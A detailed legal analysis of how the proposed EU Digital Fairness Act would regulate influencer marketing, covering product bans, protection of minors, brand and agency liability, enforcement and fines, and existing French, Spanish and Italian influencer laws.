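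Advertising cigarettes is already illegal, but Article 11(4) would also make a breach of tobacco or medicines law an unfair commercial practice. A consumer authority could then act without waiting for the health ministry.

Article 11(4) could also extend the AVMSD's bans to influencers who don't count as media services. If it covers any product that a media service may not advertise, an influencer with 5,000 followers would face the same product bans as a television channel. If it covers only products that she herself may not advertise, it would change nothing for her. The wider reading makes more sense, since a prescription medicine is no safer when a small account promotes it.

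Article 11(5) uses "dangerous" in a technical sense. Under the GPSR, a product is safe if normal or reasonably foreseeable use involves no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable for that kind of product, so a kitchen knife is safe but a toy with small magnets that come loose is not. Freshfields reports that about 45% of consumers in a 2023 BEUC survey had seen influencers promote scams or dangerous products, but respondents presumably understood "dangerous" in its everyday sense. Article 11(5) would cover only some of what they saw. A fake investment scheme, for example, is outside the GPSR, although the ordinary rules on misleading advertising apply to it.

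Article 11(5) also overlaps with existing law. Point 9 of the blacklist bans traders from giving the impression that a product can legally be sold when it can't, and the Commission already tells influencers not to advertise recalled goods. Article 11(5) would be simpler to apply because an authority would only have to show that the product was dangerous and that the influencer promoted it for payment.

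That simplicity could be unfair to influencers. Suppose an influencer promotes a hairdryer that passes every check an ordinary person could make, and a laboratory later finds that it can electrocute people. She couldn't have known, but Article 11(5), as summarised, has no exception for someone who took reasonable care. It would be fairer to penalise her only if she skipped obvious checks, such as looking the hairdryer up in Safety Gate, or left the video online after learning of the recall.

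### What happened to the list of risky products?

Before the proposal came out, the Commission seemed to be considering wider restrictions. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's 2025 consultation gave examples of potentially harmful products that influencers promote, including tobacco, vaping liquids, unhealthy food, supplements, plastic surgery and other cosmetic procedures.

*Influencers will be curbed under Michael McGrath's new EU Digital Fairness Act* (McNally, 2026), an Irish Examiner article of 7 July 2026, reported that the law was "set to restrict" the promotion of plastic surgery, gambling and risky financial products, among other things. PCH24.pl's *Influencerzy pod lupą UE. Będzie zakaz promocji operacji plastycznych i zastrzyków odchudzających?* (2026), a Polish article based on an Irish Mirror report, describes McGrath's remarks to journalists in Strasbourg. He pointed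 to the French law that bars influencers from promoting cosmetic surgery and aesthetic medicine, and PCH24.pl reports that he wanted something similar for the whole EU. He was particularly worried about children seeing promotions for surgery, gambling, risky financial products, alcohol and tobacco.

His reported remarks were less definite than the headlines. He said that the area needed strengthening and that the Commission was also looking at the substance of what influencers promote. He also noted that the EU had no exhaustive list of products influencers may not advertise, but in these remarks he did not promise to create one.

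Article 11 of the proposal of 11 November contains no specific EU-wide ban on promoting plastic surgery, gambling or risky financial products, the three examples in the Irish Examiner. Article 11(4) covers tobacco and prescription slimming injections because EU law already bans advertising them. Limoncelli, writing four days after publication, likewise describes rules on dangerous products, products prohibited by law and products inappropriate for minors.

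The Commission does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped short of the French model. One plausible reason is that the treaties limit the EU's power to harmonise health law. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a broad EU ban on tobacco advertising because it did too little to remove barriers to trade. A narrower replacement survived, so a well-drafted list could have been possible. Gambling is politically awkward because member states' rules range from near-total advertising bans to open markets. It would also be odd to ban an influencer from promoting a clinic that could still advertise on television in the same country.

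Critics of the DFA as a whole told The Brussels Times that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". That probably does not explain why the proposal omits a product list, since clinics, bookmakers and brokers would have lost more from one than social media companies would.

The omission matters most for products that are legal but easy to oversell. Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found that 58% of posts by "finfluencers", influencers who talk about money, give weak risk warnings (Rijo, 2026). Article 11(4) doesn't deal with weak warnings, because it concerns whether the law allows someone to advertise a product, and many risky investments may be advertised with a proper warning. An authority would have to use financial law or the general rules on misleading omissions. A specific duty to show risk warnings might have helped more than a ban.

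### What did Parliament ask for?

Parliament had sought stronger protection of minors for some time. On 26 November 2025 it adopted a resolution on minors online by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions, according to a newsletter on the DFA, *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The resolution counted influencer marketing among "persuasive technologies" and called on the Commission to use the DFA to protect minors better. The Commission welcomed the resolution in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026).

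Parliament adopted a second resolution on 17 September 2026, by 395 votes to 136 with 80 abstentions. Horváth (2026) reports in *Az EU nekimegy az influenszereknek is, sokkal komolyabb reklámszabályozás jöhet* that Parliament called for more uniform EU rules on influencers, agencies and platforms. It also wanted the EU to examine whether media services' rules on advertising and minors could apply to professional influencers. About 65% of those voting supported this resolution, compared with 73% for the earlier one. The two texts made different demands, so the lower share doesn't show that support for regulating influencers had fallen.

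The September resolution appears to have grown out of a report that Parliament's culture committee adopted on 14 July by 17 votes to three, with four abstentions. The committee called for an EU code of conduct for influencers and a "youth mode" that switches off targeted advertising, according to the European Parliament's *Better rules enforcement for a safer social media and online environment* (2026). It also called for children to be protected from "sharenting", in which parents post about their children online.

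The DFA would meet the request for uniform rules fairly well for influencers and brands, because Article 11 would apply directly in every member state. It would require much less of platforms. Article 11(3) and (4) would give influencers some of the duties that media rules place on broadcasters, such as not urging minors to buy, but not the ban on exploiting minors' trust. Article 11 would not set up a code of conduct.

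Article 12 would partly answer the request for a youth mode by banning adverts based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The ban would also have little effect on influencer marketing, because a 13-year-old who follows a make-up influencer sees her sponsored videos even if nobody has profiled him.

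Parliament voted on the resolution in September, only eight weeks before the proposal. By then the Commission had presumably drafted most of the text. Members of Parliament can now propose amendments to Article 11, so the resolution may be more useful for predicting what they will ask for than for judging the Commission's draft.

### Children who are influencers

Suppose a nine-year-old reviews toys on a family channel, and her parents film the videos, run the account and sign the contracts. Under Article 11, the parents would have to label the paid reviews and could not have her tell other children to buy the toys. It probably wouldn't matter that followers like the girl rather than the parents who take the payment, just as it probably wouldn't matter that followers like a computer-generated persona rather than the agency that runs it.

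An older child might be directly responsible, because the definition of a trader has no minimum age. A 15-year-old who streams games and has regular sponsors could qualify. National law would decide whether he can sign a binding contract without his parents and whether an authority can fine him. The law may well treat him as a child who needs protection from advertising when he watches videos and as a professional when he makes them, though this would be strange.

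None of these rules limits how many hours the nine-year-old spends filming, gives her a share of the money or lets her delete the videos when she is older. McGrath said in July that the DFA would not deal with influencers who use their own children to promote products, according to PCH24.pl. A 2025 study reported by the trade site Net Influencer describes the work of child influencers as a new form of child labour that puts them at risk of exploitation and loss of privacy.

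EU labour law only partly protects children who appear in influencer videos. A 1994 directive on young people at work generally requires an authority's permission before a child performs in advertising, but it applies only to people with an employment contract or employment relationship. A child actor in a commercial usually has an employer who can apply for the permit, while a girl whose father films her at home may have none, even if the family earns more from the video.

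France closed some of this gap with a law of October 2020 on children under 16 who appear in online videos. If the filming amounts to employment, the employer needs a permit. If it doesn't, parents must still declare the filming to the authorities once the videos pass certain thresholds for time or income. Part of the child's earnings then goes into a protected account until adulthood. Children don't need their parents' consent to ask platforms to remove the videos.

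Most rules that protect child influencers fall outside consumer law, which protects buyers. Labour law covers wages and working hours, and family law governs how parents manage a child's money and image. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. This can help a teenager who regrets old videos, but a nine-year-old is unlikely to use it against her parents.

Parents normally protect a child against a bad employer, but on a family channel they are in effect the employer and may depend on the income, which is a reason not to leave the child's protection entirely to them. A toy company that sponsors a video does not have this conflict and already has a contract with the family. Legislators could require the company to check, before paying, that the family has any permit national law requires for the child.

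## Who answers for a misleading promotion?

Influencers are responsible for what they say in paid posts, and the brands that pay them can be liable too. Article 11(6) of the proposed DFA would require brands to ensure that the influencers they use comply. This duty probably covers the rules on labels, minors and banned products, but not false claims about what a product does. Those claims would still fall under the general rules on misleading advertising, which don't specify when a brand is liable for something it never asked the influencer to say.

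### Hidden payment and false claims

A paid post can mislead followers about the payment, the product or both. If an influencer labels her video as an advertisement but lies about the cream she is promoting, followers may still waste €30 on it. Leaving out the label hides the fact that a company paid her, even if she describes the cream accurately.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) prohibits misleading actions and omissions. The DFA would carry over these rules, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, so authorities would deal with most false claims about products under the same rules as now.

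Article 6 of the UCPD prohibits false information about a product's benefits, risks or expected results if it is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. "This cream cleared my acne in a week" is a claim about results, even though the influencer presents it as her own experience. It is false if she still has acne, never had any, or never used the cream.

A true story can also mislead. Her acne may have cleared in a week, but if she was also taking a prescription medicine for it, followers need to know that to judge the cream. Leaving it out could be a misleading omission under Article 7, and so could failing to mention a filter that smooths her skin in the "after" picture.

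An influencer's opinions are harder to challenge than her factual claims, because no authority can test whether she likes a cream's smell. The UCPD also permits obvious exaggeration, such as "the best cream in the galaxy". But "the only cream I use" is a statement of fact, and it is false if she also uses two rival creams that she promotes in the same month.

Courts and authorities can require traders to prove their factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. An influencer who says a cream clears acne may have only a few selfies as evidence. The brand may have a laboratory study, but a study showing that the cream moisturises skin doesn't support the acne claim.

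Good faith is a weak defence. In *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on certain dates. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement. The Court of Justice held that a false statement can be misleading under Article 6 of the UCPD even if the trader took professional care. By the same reasoning, an influencer who repeats a false figure from the brand's briefing can breach the law even if she believed it. An authority might sensibly pursue only the brand, but the UCPD doesn't require it to.

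### When is the brand liable today?

Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, authorities may attribute a breach to both the influencer and the brand. The brand can be held responsible even if it had no say over the content, though having a say can affect its liability. A brand that wrote the script has in effect made the false claim itself, while one that sent its product and €500 and told the influencer to say anything they liked can better argue that the claim was the influencer's own.

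The guidance is not binding, but the Court of Justice took a similar view in *RLvS* (C-391/12, 2013). It accepted that the UCPD can in some situations apply to both businesses when one carries out a commercial practice on behalf of the other. The directive has no detailed test for cases where an influencer ignores the brand's instructions, so national courts must decide how far the brand is responsible.

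In January 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a mattress maker that had sued Amazon over misleading advertising on a website whose operator earned commission by linking to Amazon's shop. German law makes businesses liable for infringements by people they engage, but the court held that Amazon was not liable because the operator was running its own business rather than working as an extension of Amazon's.

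An influencer who joins an open affiliate programme and chooses which products to recommend is in much the same position as that operator. A brand that commissions a particular video finds it harder to avoid responsibility, because it chose the influencer, agreed on the content with her and can usually make payment conditional on what she posts.

Buyers may also have a claim against the shop that sold them the product. Under a 2019 EU directive on the sale of goods, a product must have the qualities that buyers can reasonably expect, given public statements made by or on behalf of the seller or the manufacturer. A shop could therefore have to refund a customer over a claim made by an influencer whom only the manufacturer hired. The shop can avoid this by showing that it did not know of the claim and could not reasonably have known of it. A small pharmacy might well be able to show this for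 a TikTok video.

### The Ferragni cake and a trading course

Before the proposal came out, Inside Privacy observed that consumer authorities were starting to bring cases against companies whose products influencers promote. The best-known case is about a Christmas cake.

For Christmas 2022 the Italian baker Balocco sold a pandoro, a sweet Christmas bread, branded by Chiara Ferragni, who had almost 30 million Instagram followers. It cost about €9, while Balocco's ordinary pandoro cost less than €4. The advertising gave buyers the impression that their purchases would help a Turin hospital buy a machine for treating children with bone cancer. In fact Balocco alone had donated €50,000 months before the pandoro went on sale, and the amount did not depend on sales. Ferragni's companies earned more than €1 million from the deal.

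In December 2023 the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, fined two of Ferragni's companies €400,000 and €675,000, and Balocco €420,000. A separate criminal case against Ferragni for aggravated fraud ended in January 2026 without a conviction.

An advertising label would not have solved the problem. Ferragni's name on the box showed buyers that she had a commercial interest, but they couldn't see that the donation had already been made. They were paying partly to feel they were helping a hospital. The case also fits a concern in a BEUC report, which describes how brands use influencers to improve their reputation, especially among young people.

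Article 11(6) would probably have changed little here. The general rules already allowed the AGCM to fine both sides, and Balocco had taken part in the advertising rather than merely failing to supervise it.

Article 11(6) could have mattered more in a French case. In July 2021 France's consumer authority, the DGCCRF, announced that the reality television star Nabilla Benattia-Vergara had agreed to pay €20,000. She had promoted an online trading course on Snapchat in 2018 without disclosing that she was paid. Under Article 11(6), an authority could also ask what the company that hired her had done to make sure she disclosed the payment.

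### What would "ensure" require?

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog summarises Article 11(6) as requiring brands and other traders that use influencer services to ensure, "contractually or otherwise", that the influencer complies.

On a strict reading of Article 11(6), the brand is in breach whenever the influencer breaches her own duties, while on a more lenient reading it is in breach only if it failed to take appropriate steps. Suppose a brand explains the rules, checks that the post carries the label and pays the fee, and the influencer removes the label a week later. The brand would be in breach on the strict reading but probably not on the lenient one.

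"Ensure" normally refers to a result, which favours the strict reading. But the mention of contracts suggests that the Commission was thinking about what brands do, since no contract can guarantee someone's behaviour. If the Commission had wanted brands to be liable for every mistake, it could have said so. The lenient reading is somewhat more convincing, but legislators should settle the point.

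Even then, a contract clause is unlikely to be enough. Any brand can add "the influencer shall comply with Article 11" to its standard contract and never look at a post. If that satisfied the duty, Article 11(6) would have little effect beyond adding a clause to contracts. A court would probably expect several things from a brand.

The influencer needs instructions on which label to use, where to put it and what not to say to minors. A beginner will learn more from a one-page note with a screenshot than from a reference to an EU regulation. The note could also be one of the "other" means if the parties agreed on the deal in a few messages without signing anything.

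A brand can check the label on a published post in seconds. Stories soon disappear, so it could ask for screen recordings of them. A candle shop with one influencer can watch her only video. A cosmetics multinational with 2,000 influencers can't watch everything, but it could check a sample and look more closely at those with young audiences or earlier mistakes.

A brand that finds a missing label should ask the influencer to add it. If she refuses or keeps forgetting, the brand could withhold her fee and eventually end the contract. Ending the contract after one slip would be excessive, and followers could be worse off if the unlabelled post stayed online. The contract should therefore let the brand demand a correction even after the campaign ends.

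How much a brand must do should depend on its size and the risk. An unlabelled video about candles poses less risk than one about slimming pills, even if both influencers have the same number of followers.

As with a missing label, an authority wouldn't need to show that a brand's poor supervision affected anyone's decision. It could ask the brand for its contracts, instructions and records of checks, which are much easier to obtain from one company than from 2,000 influencers.

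### Does the duty cover false claims?

Article 11(6) is part of the article on influencer marketing, so "complies" most naturally means complying with that article. The rules on misleading claims are in the part that the DFA would take over from the UCPD. On this reading, a brand would have to ensure that the influencer labels her video, but Article 11(6) would not require it to ensure that her claims about the cream are true.

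The two areas overlap in places. If she falsely presents a product as suitable for minors, she breaches Article 11(3), and the brand's duty applies. The duty could also apply if she makes a medical claim, because EU law treats a product as a medicine if someone presents it as treating a disease, and it bans advertising unapproved medicines. An ordinary cream could then become a product that nobody may advertise under Article 11(4). This route is indirect, and a court might refuse to treat a moisturiser as a medicine because of one sentence in an influencer's video.

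If "complies" meant complying with the whole regulation, the brand would have to supervise factual claims too. This would protect buyers better, since a false claim can do more harm than a missing label. But it would require much more of brands, because checking whether a cream cleared someone's acne may require medical knowledge and an honest answer from the influencer, while anyone can see whether a label is there.

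According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the Commission's consultation asked whether influencer marketing needs more disclosure, more responsibility for brands and agencies, or restrictions on certain types of claims to protect minors. These are separate options, and someone could support more responsibility for brands without wanting them to verify every personal anecdote.

### An invented cure

A skincare maker pays an influencer €3,000 for a video about a €30 moisturiser. The contract requires her to label the video as an ad and make only truthful claims from an approved list. She adds the label but says the cream cured her eczema in a week. She has never had eczema, and the cream can't cure it.

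The influencer is clearly liable. Point 17 of the UCPD's blacklist bans false claims that a product can cure illnesses, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the claim affected anyone's decision. Her label is no defence, because it discloses the payment but doesn't correct the false claim.

The skincare maker has probably complied with Article 11(6), if that paragraph covers only the duties in Article 11 and the medicines argument fails. Its position is weaker under the general rules. It commissioned the video and profits from the sales, and under the 2021 guidance it can be liable even without editorial control. The clause on truthful claims helps to show that it took care, but under *CHS Tour Services* a misleading statement is unlawful even if the trader was careful. The company's better argument is that the influencer made the statement on her own behalf, against its instructions.

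Much would depend on what else the company did, as the table shows.

| What the skincare maker did | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Never saw the video | It can argue that the claim was hers alone, but may still lose |
| Approved the video before publication | It has little defence, because it could have cut the claim |
| Shared the video on its own account | It has made the claim itself |
| Heard about the claim from a customer and did nothing | Its contract clause is worth little, because it chose not to use it |
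| Suggested the eczema story by telephone | It is responsible for the claim, whatever the written contract says |

The contract still matters between the two of them. The company could refuse to pay the €3,000, or claim damages if it has to refund customers. But it doesn't bind an authority or a buyer, because neither signed it.

For a buyer with eczema, the easiest first step would be a claim against the shop. She could argue that the cream lacks a quality the advertising promised, though a court might doubt that anyone could reasonably expect a €30 moisturiser to cure a chronic disease. Since 2022 the UCPD has also required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation. She might therefore be able to claim from the influencer or the skincare maker, but few people would go to court over €30.

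### Agencies

According to press reports by Sky TG24 (*Influencer, arriva la stretta dell'Ue*, 2026) and Limoncelli, the obligations would extend to brands and agencies, which would have to check that creators follow the rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary, however, refers to "brands and other traders using influencer services" and doesn't name agencies, so whether an agency is covered is likely to depend on what it does.

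Some agencies choose influencers, sign contracts with them and sell the whole campaign to a brand, such as a skincare maker. Such an agency uses influencers' services in the ordinary sense of the words, so Article 11(6) would probably apply to it. The skincare maker uses those services too, even though it never deals with the influencers directly. If it didn't count as using them, any brand could avoid the duty by hiring an agency.

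Other agencies manage influencers. They find them work, negotiate their fees and take a share. These agencies sell the influencer's services rather than use them, so Article 11(6) may not apply. The general rules could still apply if the agency takes part in the misleading promotion, for instance by telling the influencer to invent the eczema story.

The gap matters because a manager often knows an influencer's habits better than any brand does. The manager sees all of her posts, not just the one a brand hired her for, and would notice if she left half her ads unlabelled. In its report, BEUC asked for EU law to clarify the responsibilities of influencers' agencies as well as those of brands and platforms. Legislators could do this by naming both kinds of agency in Article 11(6).

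A post can also go unchecked when there are several companies between the brand and the influencer. A brand may hire an international agency, which hires a local one, which hires the influencer, and each may assume that another has checked the post. The brand's contract should specify who checks, but the brand should still ask for proof that the check was done.

### Platforms

A platform that only hosts the eczema video is usually not liable for it. Under the DSA, a hosting service is exempt from liability for illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. The DSA also forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post. Article 11(6) wouldn't change this, because Instagram doesn't use the influencer's services when a skincare maker pays her to post there.

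The platform's position changes when someone reports the video. The DSA requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a sufficiently clear report counts as knowledge of that content. A dermatologist's explanation that no moisturiser cures eczema might be clear enough, but "This cream did nothing for me" is not, because a disappointing product may still match its advertising.

According to Net Influencer, the DSA also requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including those from illegal content and undisclosed advertising, and requires platforms to collect identity information from influencers who act as traders. The second duty applies only to platforms where consumers can buy from traders. The identity information could help an authority find an influencer who posts under a nickname.

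A platform that paid influencers to recommend goods in its own shop would be using their services much as a brand does, so Article 11(6) would probably apply to it. The exemption for hosting other people's content would not remove a duty that arises from the platform's own deal with influencers.

### Burden and control

Before the proposal came out, industry groups wanted the EU to enforce its current law rather than add to it. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned that duplicating existing rules would burden only businesses that already comply. EASA, the alliance of advertising self-regulatory bodies, wanted authorities to enforce Articles 5 to 10 of the UCPD without expanding the blacklist.

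They are right about false claims such as the eczema story, which Article 11(6) probably wouldn't cover anyway. Their argument is less persuasive on brands' responsibility, because the Commission's Fitness Check found that this responsibility was uncertain. The Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen notes that the Fitness Check also found deficits in enforcement. A duty on brands could help enforcement, since one investigation of a large brand could affect hundreds of influencers.

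The duty would still burden small businesses. A candle shop that pays a student €50 for a video may not know it is supposed to supervise her, and an hour of legal advice would cost more than the video. Under a strict reading of "ensure", the shop would also be liable for mistakes it couldn't prevent. A standard one-page agreement from the Commission and a duty limited to reasonable steps would solve most of this problem.

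Influencers have a different reason to worry, because a brand that may be held responsible for a post has an incentive to approve every word of it. A reviewer who promised followers an honest opinion may find that the brand's lawyers have removed her criticism. Article 11 doesn't require that kind of control, since a brand can check the label, the product and any appeals to children without changing the reviewer's opinion. But if legislators extended Article 11(6) to all factual claims, many brands would insist on approving scripts, which would make some reviews less independent.

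Brands may also try to pass the risk of fines on to influencers. A contract for a €200 video could make the influencer reimburse any fine the brand receives, including one for the brand's own failure to supervise her. EU law on unfair contract terms protects consumers, so it generally wouldn't help an influencer who signs as a trader. Legislators could make such clauses invalid where the fine punishes the brand's own neglect, but still let the brand recover losses from an influencer who deliberately lied.

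Despite these problems, there are good reasons to give brands a share of the responsibility. The brand chooses the influencer, controls the payment and makes money from the sales. It is also often easier to find than the influencer, particularly if she lives in Dubai and the brand has an office in Milan. But when a seller in Shenzhen hires an influencer in Berlin, she may be the only one an authority can easily reach.

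## Who would enforce the rules, and would national influencer laws survive?

National consumer authorities would handle most enforcement of the proposed DFA's influencer rules. The Commission could step in when an infringement affects most of the EU, and could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. France, Spain and Italy already have their own influencer rules. Most of the Spanish and Italian rules would probably survive because they belong to media law, but France would have to repeal or rewrite part of its law.

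### What would follow from a breach?

Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the DFA's chapter on digital fairness unfair in itself. If an influencer posted an unlabelled paid video about a cream, an authority would only need to show that she was a trader, that someone had paid her for the promotion and that the label was missing.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this provision links the new duties to the general ban on unfair practices and its remedies. Those remedies would probably be much the same as under the UCPD, because the Commission promises in its explanatory memorandum to maintain the current level of consumer protection. The UCPD entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

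A buyer of the cream would still have to prove her own loss. Article 5(4)(c) would settle that the video was unfair, but she would have to convince a court that she wouldn't have spent the €30 if she had seen the word "advertisement". She also couldn't seek a price reduction or a cancelled contract from the influencer, who didn't sell her the cream.

Consumer organisations have a better chance, because the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. If 10,000 buyers each lost €30, their combined claim would be worth €300,000. The directive covers breaches of the UCPD. The proposal would change references to the UCPD in other EU laws into references to the DFA, so these actions would remain possible.

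Competitors can also challenge unfair practices, because the UCPD requires every member state to let them do so in court or before an authority. A rival skincare company that labels its adverts could ask a German court to order the influencer to stop, without proving that it had lost sales. Article 5(4)(c) would therefore help competitors more than buyers, because competitors seeking such an order need to prove little more than the breach.

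Article 29 of the draft would also ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter, according to Sibony and colleagues. A brand that paid an influencer's brother so that her posts looked unpaid would be an obvious target.

### From one country to the whole EU

Most influencers have their audience mainly in one country, where a single authority can deal with them. This is usually the DGCCRF in France and the AGCM in Italy, while Germany relies more on lawsuits by competitors and associations. The DFA would give all of them the same text to apply, but each country would still decide how many investigators to fund.

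The CPC network deals with cases that cross borders. If an influencer in Rotterdam misleads followers in Belgium, the Belgian authority can ask the Dutch one to investigate and stop the practice. When an infringement affects several countries, their authorities can investigate together and negotiate one set of commitments with the trader. But national authorities still must follow up on individual cases. After the 2024 sweep, they earmarked 358 of the 576 influencers for further investigation and had to contact each of the 358.

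The Commission helps coordinate joint actions but cannot enforce consumer law directly, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains. Article 30(4) of the DFA would let it do so for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", using powers in the proposed CPC Regulation.

Under the current CPC Regulation, an infringement has a Union dimension if it harms, or is likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of member states (18 of 27) that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population (roughly 300 million people). If the new regulation keeps this definition, hardly any influencer infringements would qualify, because even a popular influencer who makes videos in German has most of her audience in two or three countries.

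A cosmetics multinational could qualify if it ran unlabelled campaigns in 20 countries, each with a local influencer. No single video would reach enough of the EU, but the company's failure to supervise its influencers would be common to all 20 countries. The Commission is therefore more likely to enforce the brand's duty under Article 11(6) than to pursue influencers over missing labels.

The CPC proposal would also set deadlines for key steps in cross-border cases and improve the coordination of penalties, according to EUbusiness. Coordination also protects traders. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the ban on punishing someone twice for the same acts can apply to fines for unfair commercial practices, after Volkswagen was fined in both Italy and Germany over its diesel cars. An influencer with followers in both countries could rely on the same principle if both fined her for the same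 video.

### How large could the fines be?

Article 35 sets different limits on fines for national authorities and the Commission. In CPC cases, each member state would have to set its maximum fine at 4% or more of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover information is unavailable. The Commission could fine up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

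The national figures are the lowest maximum fines that countries could set, so a country could choose a maximum of 5% but not 3%. The UCPD has required the same since 2022, so only the Commission's fines would be new.

Suppose a skincare maker has an annual worldwide turnover of €500 million. It earns €300 million of this in 20 EU countries, including a combined €100 million in Germany, Spain and Italy. Its influencers have been hiding that they are paid, and the company has done nothing about it.

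| Who acts | Calculation | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities in Germany, Spain and Italy | 4% of €100 million | €4 million, or more if national law allows |
| Authorities in all 20 countries | 4% of €300 million | €12 million, or more if national law allows |
| National authorities without turnover data | Fixed amount | €2 million, or more if national law allows |
| Commission | 6% of €500 million | €30 million |

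For the same campaign in 20 countries, the Commission's limit is two and a half times the lowest limit that national law may set. More of the gap comes from using worldwide turnover than from the higher percentage. A limit of 4% of worldwide turnover would be €20 million, while 6% of turnover in the 20 countries would be €18 million. The gap would be larger for an American or Chinese company that makes most of its sales outside the EU.

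These are upper limits, and actual fines would usually be much lower. Under the UCPD, authorities are to consider factors such as how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, what the trader gained and whether it had broken the rules before. A company that had trained its influencers and missed a few labels should pay far less than one that told them to hide the deal.

The percentages make less sense for individuals. If national law capped fines at 4%, an influencer who earns €60,000 a year, all of it in the countries concerned, could be fined at most €2,400. She could hide a €3,000 deal, pay the maximum fine and still keep €600. Even the Commission's 6% would come to only €3,600.

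Countries can avoid this by setting higher limits, and the 4% rule doesn't apply to purely national cases. In France, Nabilla Benattia-Vergara paid €20,000 in what Wery (2021), in *Une influenceuse mise à l'amende pour pratiques commerciales trompeuses*, describes as a settlement. That would be 4% of a €500,000 turnover. A fixed minimum, or a fine linked to the fee for the hidden advert, would suit influencers better than a percentage of turnover.

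It is also unclear where an influencer earns her turnover. If a French brand pays an influencer in Vienna to reach German followers, the invoice goes to France, the money arrives in Austria and any harm occurs in Germany. Counting the fee as German turnover seems most sensible, because the brand is paying to reach Germans.

The €2 million rule could produce absurd results, because an influencer whose accounts don't show what she earned would face a maximum fine more than 800 times the €2,400 in the earlier example. No sensible authority would fine her that much, and EU law requires penalties to be proportionate. Legislators could still add a lower maximum for individuals, since someone who started making paid videos last month may not have a year's accounts.

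### Influencers and brands outside the EU

The DFA would apply to an influencer in Dubai who promotes products to followers in France, but it would be harder to enforce against her. A French authority can fine her, but a court in Dubai may not help collect the fine.

The CPC proposal would require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in the EU who would cooperate with the authorities. This would help the authorities act against a Chinese shop or an American supplement brand. It is less clear whether the duty would cover an individual influencer, since both EUbusiness and Xinhua refer to companies. A representative would also be of limited use if the influencer had no assets in the EU and ignored a fine.

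Under the current CPC Regulation, authorities can also order a hosting service to remove content or restrict access to it if nothing else would work and consumers face serious harm. The serious harm condition makes this power suitable for posts promoting dangerous slimming pills, but probably not for a single unlabelled lipstick ad.

*Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), by the European retail association EuroCommerce, goes further and proposes a power to temporarily limit or suspend a company's access to the EU market. This would worry a foreign shop more than a foreign influencer, who might simply open a new account. The proposed representative would matter most when there is no brand in the EU to pursue instead.

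### What do France, Spain and Italy require now?

France has the most extensive law, adopted on 9 June 2023. It covers influencers of every size and bars them from promoting, among other things, cosmetic surgery, aesthetic medicine, nicotine pouches and certain risky financial products. They may promote gambling only on platforms that can keep minors out. Breaking these bans can lead to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

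The Commission objected in 2023 that parts of France's influencer law conflicted with EU rules, including the rule that online services are generally regulated by the country where they are established. France then amended the law by an ordinance of 6 November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. The ordinance accepted equivalent labels and brought other parts of the law closer to EU requirements.

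Brands and influencers in France also need a written contract for larger deals. The French government notice *Contracts between brands and influencers more regulated from 2026* (Service-Public, 2025) states that a decree of 28 November 2025 set the threshold at €1,000 excluding tax from 1 January 2026. Both money and benefits in kind count, so a €700 fee and a €400 hotel stay for the same campaign would exceed it.

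The contract must set out the parties' rights and obligations, and state that French law applies if the activity targets an audience in France. De Gaulle Fleurance, a law firm, warns that parties without a compliant contract risk having their agreement declared void. The 2023 law also makes the brand, the influencer and any agent involved jointly liable for damage they cause to others in carrying out the contract. A person who wins damages can claim the whole amount from any of them, usually the brand, because it has the most money.

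France is still adding rules. A decree of 30 March 2026 specifies what influencers must tell followers when they promote publicly funded professional training, according to a legal article on consultation.avocat.fr. De Gaulle Fleurance mentions a possible second influencer act.

Spain regulates only the largest influencers, whom its audiovisual law calls "users of special relevance". A royal decree of April 2024 set three conditions, all of which an influencer must meet:

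- a gross income of at least €300,000 a year from video-sharing platforms
- at least one million followers on one platform, or two million in total
- at least 24 videos a year.

Influencers covered by the Spanish rules must enter a state register, protect minors from harmful content and follow the audiovisual law's advertising rules. An influencer with five million followers and an income of €250,000 is exempt. The Spanish rules therefore don't cover most hidden advertising, although ordinary consumer law applies to everyone who counts as a trader.

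Italy also focuses on large accounts, but its rules cover more people because influencers qualify with either 500,000 followers or a million average monthly views. In July 2025 the communications regulator, AGCOM, adopted a code of conduct for them that covers advertising, the protection of minors, copyright and the accuracy of information. Fines can reach €250,000, or €600,000 for breaches of the rules on minors. The consumer authority, the AGCM, can still act against misleading adverts by accounts of any size, as it did over Ferragni's cake.

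### What would full harmonisation displace?

The UCPD already prevents member states from adding stricter rules within its scope. In *VTB-VAB* (C-261/07, 2009), the Court of Justice rejected a Belgian ban on combined offers, in which a trader gives customers something extra with a purchase. Such offers were not on the UCPD's blacklist, so Belgium could not prohibit them without examining whether each one was unfair. National influencer rules could be challenged on the same ground today.

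Article 11 would make the objection easier to raise. France can currently argue that its labelling rule only spells out the UCPD's general duty to make commercial intent clear, but that argument would fail once an EU regulation itself prescribed the wording.

But full harmonisation applies only within the law's scope. The UCPD protects consumers' economic interests and does not affect national rules on health and safety or contract law. It also allows stricter national rules on financial services. The table assumes that the DFA would keep these limits, which seems likely because the Commission has promised to carry over the UCPD's substance.

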